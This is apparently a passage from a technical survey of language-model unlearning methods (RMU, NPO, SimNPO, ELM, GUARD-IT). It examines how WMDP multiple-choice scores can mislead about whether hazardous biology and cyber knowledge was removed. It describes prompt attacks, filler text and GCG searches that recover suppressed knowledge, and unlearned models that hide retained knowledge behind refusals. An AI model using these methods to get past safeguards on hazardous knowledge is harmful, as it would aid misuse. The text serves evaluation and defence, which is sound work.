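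Li and colleagues saw something similar on WMDP with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers and a penalty for drifting on ordinary text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but MMLU dropped to 44.7% and the MT-Bench grade fell from 7.33 to 1.00. They had an interest in RMU coming out ahead, though they searched a range of settings for LLMU. A plausible reason the biology score fell so little is that making a paper's text less likely does little to stop a model from choosing the right answer out of four.

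Zhang and colleagues proposed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It comes from a kind of training that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

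In this formula π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. As the text becomes less likely, the fraction shrinks towards zero and so does the loss, which can't go any lower. The updates point in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but NPO multiplies each one by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

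At the start, the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. With β at 1, once a text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, w is about 0.02 and training has almost stopped lowering the text's probability. With β at 0.1, w at the same point is still about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues report that NPO was the first method to get reasonable results on TOFU when half of the material had to be removed, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, compared their own method with gradient ascent and NPO when removing 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors. Gradient ascent reduced general ability to zero in Llama models of all three sizes they tried. NPO lowered it from 0.60 to 0.45 in the smallest and from 0.63 to 0.61 in the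 largest.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found a flaw in NPO's comparison with the original model. Suppose the original model gave a high probability to the correct month of the Velmora festival and a low one to the mayor's name. NPO lowers both probabilities relative to where they began, so it keeps suppressing the mayor's name long after the model has stopped producing it, and suppresses the month too little. The weight also doesn't help distinguish between examples at the start of unlearning, when it is close to 1 for all of them.

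Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which tests several unlearning methods, writes the loss out as follows (with a bar added here for the average):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\,\overline{\log p_\theta}(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The barred term is the average log-probability per token of the answer. Averaging keeps long answers from counting as unlikely just because of their length. The function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and γ is an optional margin. The weight now depends on the model's current confidence in the answer. With β at 4.5 and no margin, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.77, and one at 0.5 gets about 0.08. Training therefore focuses more on answers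 the model still gives confidently, such as the month of the festival.

### What word-based methods leave in the weights

Unlike RMU, these methods can in principle change any weight in the model, which makes removal possible but not necessarily likely. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue that the whole family equates losing certain words with losing the knowledge behind them. A model can achieve a low NPO loss on "The festival takes place in March" and still complete "The kites go up in the third month, which is" with "March".

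They also object that the loss doesn't specify where the removed probability should go. The model may confidently state a falsehood if the probability moves to "April", or write nonsense if it spreads over thousands of irrelevant words. The forgetting is also uneven. When Yang and colleagues followed individual examples through training on TOFU, even the best existing method of this type removed too much on some and barely affected others, so an average score can hide many facts that remain in the model.

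Some evidence also suggests that the changes to the weights are shallow. Turani and colleagues cite earlier findings that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, can bring back memorised text that fine-tuning had suppressed. Rounding adds no information about the text, so if it restores the text, the text was still in the weights and the unlearning consisted of adjustments small enough to round away.

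### Training a model to write as if it did not know

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced ELM, which trains a model with three losses. The erase loss shifts the model's word probabilities on the dangerous subject towards those of a writer who doesn't know the subject. The retain loss protects the model's other knowledge, and the fluency loss keeps the resulting text readable. A model trained this way should answer a question about Velmora with a smooth, vague sentence about small towns and their festivals.

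On Zephyr-7B, ELM reached 29.7% on biology with MMLU at 56.6%, about the same as RMU. An ablation, in which the researchers removed or replaced one component at a time, shows that the choice of target matters. When they replaced the ignorant writer with a random target, biology stayed at 57.9%, although cybersecurity still fell to 28.7%. Asked about the erased biology, the full method gave a short grammatical sentence with no useful content, while the random version produced broken fragments. Yet their MT-Bench grades were almost the same, at 7.1 and 7.0. A general conversation test can miss incoherent answers on one subject, so an evaluator should read some answers on that subject.

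Fluent answers that show no hazardous knowledge are better for users than gibberish, but they are harder to evaluate. Gibberish shows that someone has tampered with the model, whereas a vague answer could come from a model that never read about Velmora or from one that retains the knowledge but has learned not to output it. Both models would satisfy the erase loss, because it depends only on word probabilities. Except in methods designed to resist retraining, none of the losses used here includes a term for how easily the knowledge could be restored.

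### Redirecting activations at run time

In May 2026, Turani and colleagues published a method, GUARD-IT, that changes no weights at all. It works in two phases.

Before deployment, a program sorts the forget texts into clusters by topic. It runs each cluster through the model and records the average activations at one layer, then does the same for the retain texts as a whole. This produces a small set of directions that are stored outside the model.

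When a question comes in, a separate small model compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the main model runs as usual. If something is, the program averages the directions of the matching clusters and removes whatever part they share with the retain texts. It rescales what is left into a steering vector, **v̂**, and subtracts a fraction α of it from the activations **h** (this α is unrelated to the one in RMU):

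$$\mathbf{h}'=\left(\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\right)\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

The fraction on the right restores the activations to their original length. If **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the program subtracts (3, 0), the result is (0, 4), which the fraction rescales to (0, 5). This changes the activations' direction but not their length, whereas RMU depends on making them larger.

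GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its MMLU score from 58.90% to 58.05%. Random guessing on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions would score between about 23% and 27%, so GUARD-IT's result is indistinguishable from chance. RMU's 28.2% on the same model is slightly above that range. The comparison is loose because Turani and colleagues took the RMU figures from the WMDP paper, and their scores for the model before unlearning differ slightly from that paper's. They tested only one model on WMDP and reported no biology results.

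The GUARD-IT paper acknowledges that anyone who has the weights, or who deletes the library, gets the original model back. It recommends GUARD-IT for closed services, as a complement to removing knowledge from weights that a developer plans to publish. Even in a closed service, the gate can miss some of the questions it is meant to catch. On TOFU it recognised 86% of them, and 74% when the researchers wrapped them in common jailbreaks.

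The gated rotation is harder to distinguish from unlearning than a filter that makes the model refuse. Turani and colleagues tested this by keeping the same gate but replacing the rotation with an added instruction to refuse. On TOFU, the refusing model still gave high probability to the true answers, so a tester who looked at the probabilities would have found them. With the rotation, those probabilities fell. A WMDP score depends on which of the four answer letters has the highest probability, so it can't expose this kind of suppression in the way it might expose a refusal.

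When GUARD-IT was used to unlearn two of TOFU's 200 invented authors, the standard statistical test found no significant difference between the model's answers and those of a model that had never seen the material. The test did find a difference when the target was ten authors, which suggests that the two-author test had too few questions to detect one. GUARD-IT also made the model appear less familiar with the forgotten material than with material it had never seen, and an attacker who knew to expect this could still pick out the forgotten items fairly well.

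A near-chance score alone therefore can't show that knowledge was removed. A model with GUARD-IT scores at chance on cybersecurity with every weight unchanged, so it certainly still has all the knowledge. RMU, NPO and ELM may well destroy some of it, but their WMDP scores could be the same even if they destroyed none.

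## Running and reading the multiple-choice score

To compute the WMDP score, a program gives the model one question at a time, with no solved examples (a zero-shot test). A prompt about Velmora would start with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about festivals follow, then give the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program compares the probabilities of only the four letters, takes the most probable one as the model's answer, and checks it against the answer key.

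Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to "I", the start of a refusal, 4% to "C" and 2% to each of the other three answer letters. The program records C, the most likely of the four answer letters. A model therefore gets a score even if it would refuse the question or reply with gibberish in conversation.

Li and colleagues ran the questions with version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness, a free program for standard tests, because small changes in a prompt's layout can change a model's score. An evaluator should run the same version on both the original and the unlearned model, for both WMDP and MMLU, instead of taking the original model's scores from another paper. For example, Li and colleagues measured 63.7% on biology for Zephyr-7B before unlearning, while Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 64.65% in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*.

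### Distance from chance

A model that guesses rarely scores exactly 25%. If it answers *n* questions and has a probability *p* of getting each one right, its score typically misses *p* by about one standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 0.25, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the 1,273 biology questions, 1.0 for the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, and 2.1 for the 408 chemistry questions. A model that guesses at random scores within two standard errors of 25% about 95% of the time. On biology, that range is 22.6% to 27.4%.

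After RMU, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B all scored too high to be simply guessing. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biology, about five standard errors above chance, and 28.2% on cybersecurity, about three above. A guesser would reach that biology score less than once in a million tries and that cybersecurity score roughly once in two thousand. In both subjects, Yi-34B was more than four standard errors above chance and Mixtral-8x7B was at least six above.

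If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

$$k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this formula, before RMU Zephyr-7B could answer about 52% of the biology questions without guessing. Afterwards it could answer about 8%, or roughly 105 questions. These could be spread across the subject or concentrated in one topic. One of the six biology topics has 135 questions, and a model that scored 83% on it and at chance on the other five would also score 31.2% overall. An evaluator should therefore ask for scores by topic, though with 135 questions the standard error at chance rises to 3.7 points.

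The same arithmetic helps in comparing methods. ELM's 29.7% on biology looks better than RMU's 31.2%, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, treating the two scores as independent, so the scores don't separate the methods. (Both models answered the same questions, so someone with the answers to each question could make a sharper comparison.)

The formula also leaves out variation between unlearning runs. Pal and colleagues repeated RMU and NPO five times with different random samples of the forget texts. The biology scores typically varied by 1.2 to 1.8 points from run to run, and NPO's cybersecurity scores by up to 4.2 points. A small advantage in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that a method is better.

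### Right answers without the question

A model can score above chance without knowing the answers, because question writers often make the right option longer and more carefully qualified than the wrong ones. A reader who has never heard of Velmora might still pick "in March, when the valley winds are steady" over "in June", "in August" and "in October".

Models can often answer WMDP's biology questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right. When they gave three language models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. A model might also do well because it saw the published test during training, but Llama 3.3's stated training cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP's release.

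All three models got the same 405 questions right. If their correct answers had been independent, they would have shared only about 180, so they were probably using many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

O'Brien and colleagues also made WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, a version in which the model can't compare the options. The program runs the model four times per question, each time with a different option written in as the answer, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. Longer answers are less probable because they have more tokens, so the program averages the log-probability over the tokens. For example, if a two-token answer has a total log-probability of −3 and a ten-token answer has −10, the averages are −1.5 and −1.0, so the program chooses the longer answer even though its total is lower.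 Some questions make no sense without the full list of options, such as those that include "all of the above". They used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and removed them, which left 1,076 questions.

Scores on both the shortcut questions and the remaining questions depend partly on knowledge and partly on other things. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. The table compares the model trained on all the data with one of two models trained on filtered data, the one with the lighter filter.

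| Biology questions | Number | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% |
| Shortcut questions | 405 | 73.33% | 56.79% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.20% | 33.87% |

Filtering lowered the score by more than 16 points on the shortcut questions and by 9 on the robust subset. The heavier filter lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points. If those questions tested only the ability to spot a long option, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. Some of the options are probably statements that a model can recognise as true without seeing the question. Discarding all 405 questions therefore loses some evidence about knowledge, so it is safer to report both sets.

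A failed experiment in the same paper suggests how strong the cues can be. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to lower their test scores, but this often raised them. They suspected that the false texts made the models more sensitive to biological language, and so better at exploiting cues in the answer options.

An evaluator can find out how much of an unlearned model's score comes from cues in the answer choices by running the test again without the questions. If the model scores 31% both with and without the questions, its remaining right answers are little evidence of hazardous knowledge. If its score falls to 25% without the questions, the model was using the questions. The cloze version is a useful second check, but it is harder for every model, so the evaluator also needs the model's cloze score from before unlearning.

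### A score at chance from a damaged model

The shortcuts make a score near 25% harder to interpret. A model that knew no hazardous biology but could still read and compare options should score higher than that on the full biology set. The filtered model in the table scored 41%, ten points more than Zephyr-7B after RMU. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ in other ways and the filter may have missed some texts, but it suggests that unlearning can remove more than knowledge, including the ability to take a test on the subject.

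RMU could do this directly. If it scrambled the activations on a WMDP question perfectly, the later layers would receive almost the same input after every "Answer:", and the model would choose the same letter each time. With the right answers divided evenly among the letters, it would score 25% regardless of what knowledge its weights still held. This is an inference from how RMU works, but the text that unlearned models write makes it plausible. Pal and colleagues gave the openings of biology papers to a Zephyr-7B model that had undergone RMU, and it continued them with strings of punctuation and stray words. A model that had never read the papers would more likely continue with a grammatical but wrong sentence.

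The simplest check is to count how often the model picks each letter. Suppose a test has 200 questions about Velmora, with each letter correct 50 times, and an unlearned model answers A on 192 of them. It gets 48 of the A questions right, perhaps two of the others, and scores 25%. A working model that doesn't know the subject might also score 25%, so the total score can't distinguish the two, but its answers would be spread over all four letters.

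Changing the order of the options helps show whether the model is reading them. A model that reads them will tend to choose the same option when it moves from B to D, even if that option is wrong, while a model stuck on A will choose whatever is now at A. It also helps to record the total probability the model gives the four letters. If that was 95% before unlearning and is 0.1% afterwards, the program is choosing the most probable of four letters that the model now almost never produces.

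When a model fails these checks, its WMDP score is evidence that it can't take the test, and the evaluator has to find out what it knows another way. A score well below chance would also be a warning. Guessing would almost never produce a score of 15% on the biology questions, since that is eight standard errors below the expected 25%. A model would have to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones to avoid them so consistently.

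A model may also have the knowledge but little practice with four-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of their models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out the hazardous subjects. Scores on the robust subset rose from 43.55% to 45.62% in the unfiltered model and from 33.87% to 35.83% in the filtered one. The gap between the models hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it. This test is harder to interpret for an unlearned model, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning. A higher score might mean that the model learned the format or that hidden knowledge came back.

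### The same score from a twentieth of the texts

If unlearning worked by removing the facts in the forget set one by one, a method given only a few of the texts should remove only a few of the facts. Pal and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with random samples of the forget texts. They report the share of wrong answers, and the table shows these results as accuracy.

| Method and subject | Before | Whole forget set | Random 5% |
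|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.65% | 30.54% | 27.97% |
| NPO, biology | 64.65% | 25.89% | 27.53% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.49% | 26.43% | 26.68% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.49% | 31.81% | 32.81% |

Unlearning with 5% of the forget texts worked about as well as using all of them, and the model lost no more of its general knowledge. With NPO on biology, the MMLU score was 54.12% after training on the sample and 52.20% after training on the whole set. More sophisticated ways of choosing the texts were rarely much better than random selection. But training on a small sample took many more passes. RMU normally goes through its forget texts once, but with 1% of them it needed more than 70 passes to get a comparable score.

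A further experiment suggests that this result may owe more to keywords in the sampled texts than to the generalisation from limited samples that Li and colleagues wanted. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words most closely tied to the subject, deleted everything else, and ran unlearning on the remaining strings of keywords. After 300 passes, this had produced most, but not all, of the usual drop in the biology score.

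A list of keywords contains very few facts. If a developer ran RMU on "Velmora, kite, festival, Velmora, kite", nothing in the training text would connect the festival with March. The model could still learn to produce noise whenever those words came up, and it would then fail every question about the festival. The keyword result fits suppression better than it fits the removal of individual facts, but it doesn't rule out removal, since training on keywords might damage the parts of the model that the whole subject depends on.

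Pal and colleagues attribute the ease of unlearning on WMDP more to the benchmark than to the methods. They suspect that the forget texts overlap so much that a few can stand in for the rest, which makes unlearning easier than it would be on a more varied collection. When they fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated material, such as school mathematics problems, the forgotten knowledge began to return. In some cases it returned faster in models that had unlearned from a small sample, even though the models had the same WMDP score before fine-tuning.

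An evaluator can therefore infer little about how thorough the unlearning was from the size of the forget set. A model unlearned on 25,000 papers may retain as much hazardous knowledge as one unlearned on a small fraction of them.

### Whether the questions stand for the hazard

Even an accurate score only measures knowledge of WMDP's questions. The main evidence that it extends to more dangerous material is Li and colleagues' check with 122 withheld biology questions. Zephyr-7B's public and withheld scores changed together, but this was one model measured twice. A comparison this small could also miss a real difference. If the unlearned model's true accuracy were 38% on the withheld questions and 31% on the public ones, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about one time in three. The check also can't distinguish lost knowledge from damage, because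 a model that answered A to every biology question would fall to chance on both sets. Comparing the two scores across many undamaged models that know different amounts of biology would be more convincing.

Li and colleagues cite this result as a demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". That goes too far, because the model only had to answer the withheld questions, not carry out a task. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. They also address the objection that equipment and materials, not knowledge, are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. They answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower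 that obstacle, and that more knowledge adds to the danger even while the obstacle remains.

A model with a low score can still use a fact it lacks if a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues saw their filtered models do this with biology abstracts.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a gap between models' knowledge of cybersecurity and their practical skill. Meta tested its Code World Model (CWM), which writes and reasons about computer code, and three other open-weight models on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and on practical exercises. The exercises included Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions, and ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. The models had a command line and Python, and ten attempts of 15 minutes each.

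| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench, of 40 | Machines fully compromised, of 10 | Average share of intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 0 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 | 41.9% |

All four models answered well over half of the questions correctly, but none fully compromised any machine, even though Meta told them what kinds of weakness to look for and a model that failed a step received the correct result and could go on to the next.

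The two models with higher WMDP scores also completed more of the intermediate steps. On Cybench, however, the model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest challenges and the one with the lowest solved the most, though with 40 challenges the difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance. Meta also notes that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task, so its results may understate its ability. The exercises show that a model can score in the sixties on WMDP and still fail at every complete attack in a test. The three comparison models date from 2025, so the results don't show what newer systems can do.

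An unlearning claim depends on the opposite inference, that a low score means a lack of ability. That inference is more reasonable, provided the knowledge really is absent, because someone who knows none of the components of a job will usually struggle with the whole job.

### Who still uses it in 2026

Developers such as Meta and xAI still report WMDP, mainly to measure how much a new model knows. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists WMDP among its benchmarks, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on WMDP next to one on a harder test of practical virology.

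The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent chemistry scores on all 408 questions. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77% and Beam itself 62.4%. The standard error for the top three scores is about two points, so their order isn't meaningful. GPT-4 scored 64.7% on the same questions when Li and colleagues tested it in 2024. The report describes Beam's score as a sign of limited capability, which is true only relative to other 2026 models. It also cautions that higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model can make chemical weapons.

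Scores from different developers often aren't directly comparable. Meta let its models write up to 65,536 tokens before answering, tried several system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) and reported the best results. In its biology and chemistry tests, it used another language model to extract the final answer from badly formatted replies. Unlearning experiments usually allow no reasoning and score a single answer letter. A developer who plans to offer an unlearned model that reasons before it answers should test it that way too, because a model that scores low on the single-letter test may score higher when it can reason.

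Researchers who design unlearning methods mostly keep the original arrangement. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports accuracy on both the biology and cybersecurity questions and MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests its method on WMDP. The method freezes the model's own weights and inserts small adapters, which are extra sets of weights that alter the activations passing through them. Removing the adapters restores the original model, as deleting the stored directions does with GUARD-IT.

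## Asking in other ways, and asking harmless questions nearby

A WMDP score comes from one set of questions in one format. Evaluators can ask for the same knowledge in other words, languages and formats to see whether the model fails only on the original version. They can also check whether unlearning removed useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind by asking harmless questions close to the unlearned subject.

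### Rewording the question

Suppose that after unlearning, a model fails to identify the month of Velmora's kite festival. An evaluator might repeat the question in Portuguese, put it in a traveller's letter, or place it after a paragraph about gardening. None of these versions contains the answer, so if the model now picks "March" well above chance, unlearning did not remove the fact.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, ran this check on eight unlearning methods, using WMDP's biology questions and models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They restyled the questions, translated them, removed technical terms, or put solved examples or unrelated filler text before them. They assumed an attacker who can see the model's answers and token probabilities but not its weights, and who knows which benchmark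 the developer used.

Scores stayed low for seven of the eight methods, including RMU and TAR (a method built to withstand retraining). The exception was ELM, which trains a model to write like someone new to the subject. The ELM model scored about 30% on the ordinary questions but 57.3% with one kind of filler text, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. The filler restored roughly three quarters of the lost score and contained no biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Jang and colleagues don't know why this filler worked when the other changes did much less. They suggest that its unusual sequence of tokens may disrupt whatever pattern the ELM model had learned to suppress.

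If they had left out that one filler, ELM would have looked far more secure. An evaluator should therefore report the result for the most successful prompt, because an average over all prompts can hide it. Picking the best of many prompts inflates the result slightly. If a model guesses on the 1,273 biology questions under ten prompts, its best score will typically be about two points above chance. Luck could therefore explain a rise from 25% to 27%, but not a score of 57.3%.

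Of the seven methods that held up when the questions were asked in other ways, RMU and two others left scores roughly unchanged on tinyMMLU, a sample of 100 MMLU questions. TAR and the other three reduced the model's general ability, which, as Jang and colleagues note, also makes right answers harder to elicit. They wrote all their changes to the questions in advance and didn't adapt them to the model that resisted, so their test is closer to a curious user's questions than to a determined attack.

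### Whether the answer hides behind the format

A model might retain an answer but fail to give it in the expected form. To test this, Jang and colleagues scored each model twice, once on the token it produced and once on which of the four answer letters had the highest probability. If refusals or gibberish were masking retained answers, the second score should be much higher than the first. The two scores mostly agreed, and they concluded that unlearned models are unlikely to retain knowledge masked in this way.

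RMU's Zephyr-7B model produced a plain letter on only 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were right. Li and colleagues used letter probabilities to score RMU on Zephyr-7B on every question, and got 31.2%. The plain-letter answers account for about 16 of those points (40% of 40%), which leaves about 15 from the other 60% of the questions, where the model wrote gibberish. On these rounded figures, the model's preferred letter was right on about a quarter of those questions, which is chance, so its letter probabilities showed no sign of knowledge that the gibberish was hiding.

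The accuracy of the well-formed answers is harder to explain, since 40% on some 500 questions is far above chance. RMU may have scrambled those questions less and left some knowledge usable. Their answer options may also make the correct answer easy to guess. Running the same questions without their stems would help separate these explanations.

Free-text answers can mislead in the opposite direction. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine methods on WMDP's biology material in several formats. One method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The model often declined to answer in free text but still scored high on multiple-choice questions about the same material. A tester who used only free text would have mistaken its refusals for forgetting.

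Refusals can also disappear when the user asks again. Gu and colleagues applied the same refusal training to a model that had already undergone RMU. The model declined 63% of questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after a follow-up question. Their own method, ReVa, steers the activations on forgotten material towards those the model has when it admits ignorance. With ReVa, the model declined 61% at first and 45% both times. With RMU alone, it declined about 1%. It gave made-up or broken answers instead, which are worse than a refusal for an honest user who takes them seriously. None of these rates measures removal, because a developer can train a model to decline consistently whether or not it has the knowledge.

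Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods chose it very often, but this was a preference for the last position, since they chose an irrelevant sentence about the weather nearly as often when it replaced "I don't know". With the options shuffled, NPO's model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five.

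In November 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported a similar gap from a controlled study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but the results changed when the researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers don't mention WMDP in their summary, so the study supports rewording questions in general but isn't evidence about any particular WMDP score.

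### Letting a program search for the prompt

A stronger check uses a program to search for a prompt that works on the particular model. Li and colleagues tried this on Yi-34B with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a question and uses the model's gradients to repeatedly change the string so that a chosen opening of an answer becomes more likely. They took one question each from biology and cybersecurity, removed the answer options, and reworded the questions so that the original model would refuse them. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single processor.

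Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative, and two questions can't support much more. If an attack works on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it fails on two picked at random is

$$(1-p)^2$$

An attack that works on half of questions has a 25% chance of failing on both of two questions. Even one that works on 77% of questions would fail on both about one time in twenty. To rule out with the usual 95% confidence that an attack works on more than 5% of questions, an evaluator would need to see it fail on 59 in a row.

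The attack was also a poor match for RMU. GCG is designed to get past refusals by making the model begin its answer compliantly, because a model that begins that way tends to carry on. A compliant opening does not unscramble an RMU model's activations. Li and colleagues' result does show that an attack that easily beats refusal training fails against RMU on two questions, which is useful to a company choosing between those safeguards.

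A search can also succeed because the prompt gives away the answer. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), tried an attack in which one language model writes and refines prompts for another. The attacking model sometimes wrote the answer into its prompt. The researchers could detect that, but they couldn't reliably catch hints, and they dropped the attack. For Velmora, a hint might be a remark that kite flyers love the first winds of spring, which could let a model that had never heard of the town guess "March". An evaluator should therefore run the same prompts on a never-trained control, a comparable model trained without the material.

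### How an average hides a lost subject

RMU barely lowered the average MMLU score, but Li and colleagues also reported results for four MMLU subjects close to the material they were removing. The table gives the percentage scores before and after RMU.

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
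| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored at chance on virology questions that Li and colleagues describe as introductory. Computer security scores dropped by 20 to 38 points, though all three models stayed well above chance. Scores in college biology and computer science, which are less closely related to the hazardous knowledge, fell modestly or not at all. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to their retain set of Wikipedia articles, which included no virology for RMU to preserve.

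These losses barely affect the MMLU average because virology has only 166 of the benchmark's roughly 14,000 questions and computer security has only 100. Zephyr-7B answered about 64 fewer of these questions correctly after RMU, which lowered its overall score by less than half a point. If it had lost everything it knew about both subjects and guessed, the average would have dropped by only 0.6 points, so a developer could remove a whole discipline and still truthfully report that general knowledge was almost unchanged.

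Reporting the virology score separately is an improvement, but those questions measure knowledge imprecisely. GPT-4 answered 94% of the college biology questions correctly but only 58% of the virology ones, barely more than Yi-34B. When such different models score about the same, errors in the questions or answer key are a likely cause. MMLU also has no questions aimed at the specialist knowledge closest to what WMDP covers, such as what a working virologist would ask about.

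*Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates test questions to find harmless knowledge an unlearned model has lost, rather than relying on a fixed test. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test cases, all of which the original model could answer. That is the highest figure from a search for weak spots, so an ordinary user would meet such failures less often, but it shows how much a standard benchmark can miss.

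### WMDP++

Diamant and colleagues combined attacks and nearby questions in one benchmark, WMDP++. It keeps the WMDP questions and MMLU and adds two measures: the model's highest WMDP score under several attacks, and its score on boundary questions, which are harmless expert questions close in subject to the unlearned material.

One attack was an improved version of GCG, which needs access to the model's weights. The other two need only the ability to send the model messages. Diamant and colleagues ran everything on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after applying each of five unlearning methods, four of which were mentioned earlier. The fifth, OrthoGrad, removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with a small retain set. The table gives the biology results in percent.

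| Model and method | WMDP, plain | WMDP, strongest attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
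| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

On Llama-3-8B, the plain test doesn't distinguish RMU from SimNPO, which adjusts word probabilities, because both score at chance (25.0% and 26.1%). Under the strongest attack, SimNPO's score rises to 60.1%, recovering 79% of what it had lost, while RMU's rises to 28.1%, recovering 7%. SimNPO had clearly only suppressed the knowledge. The attacks probably weren't just supplying the right answers, since RMU's model stayed near chance under them, but a never-trained control would be stronger evidence, and the tables don't include one.

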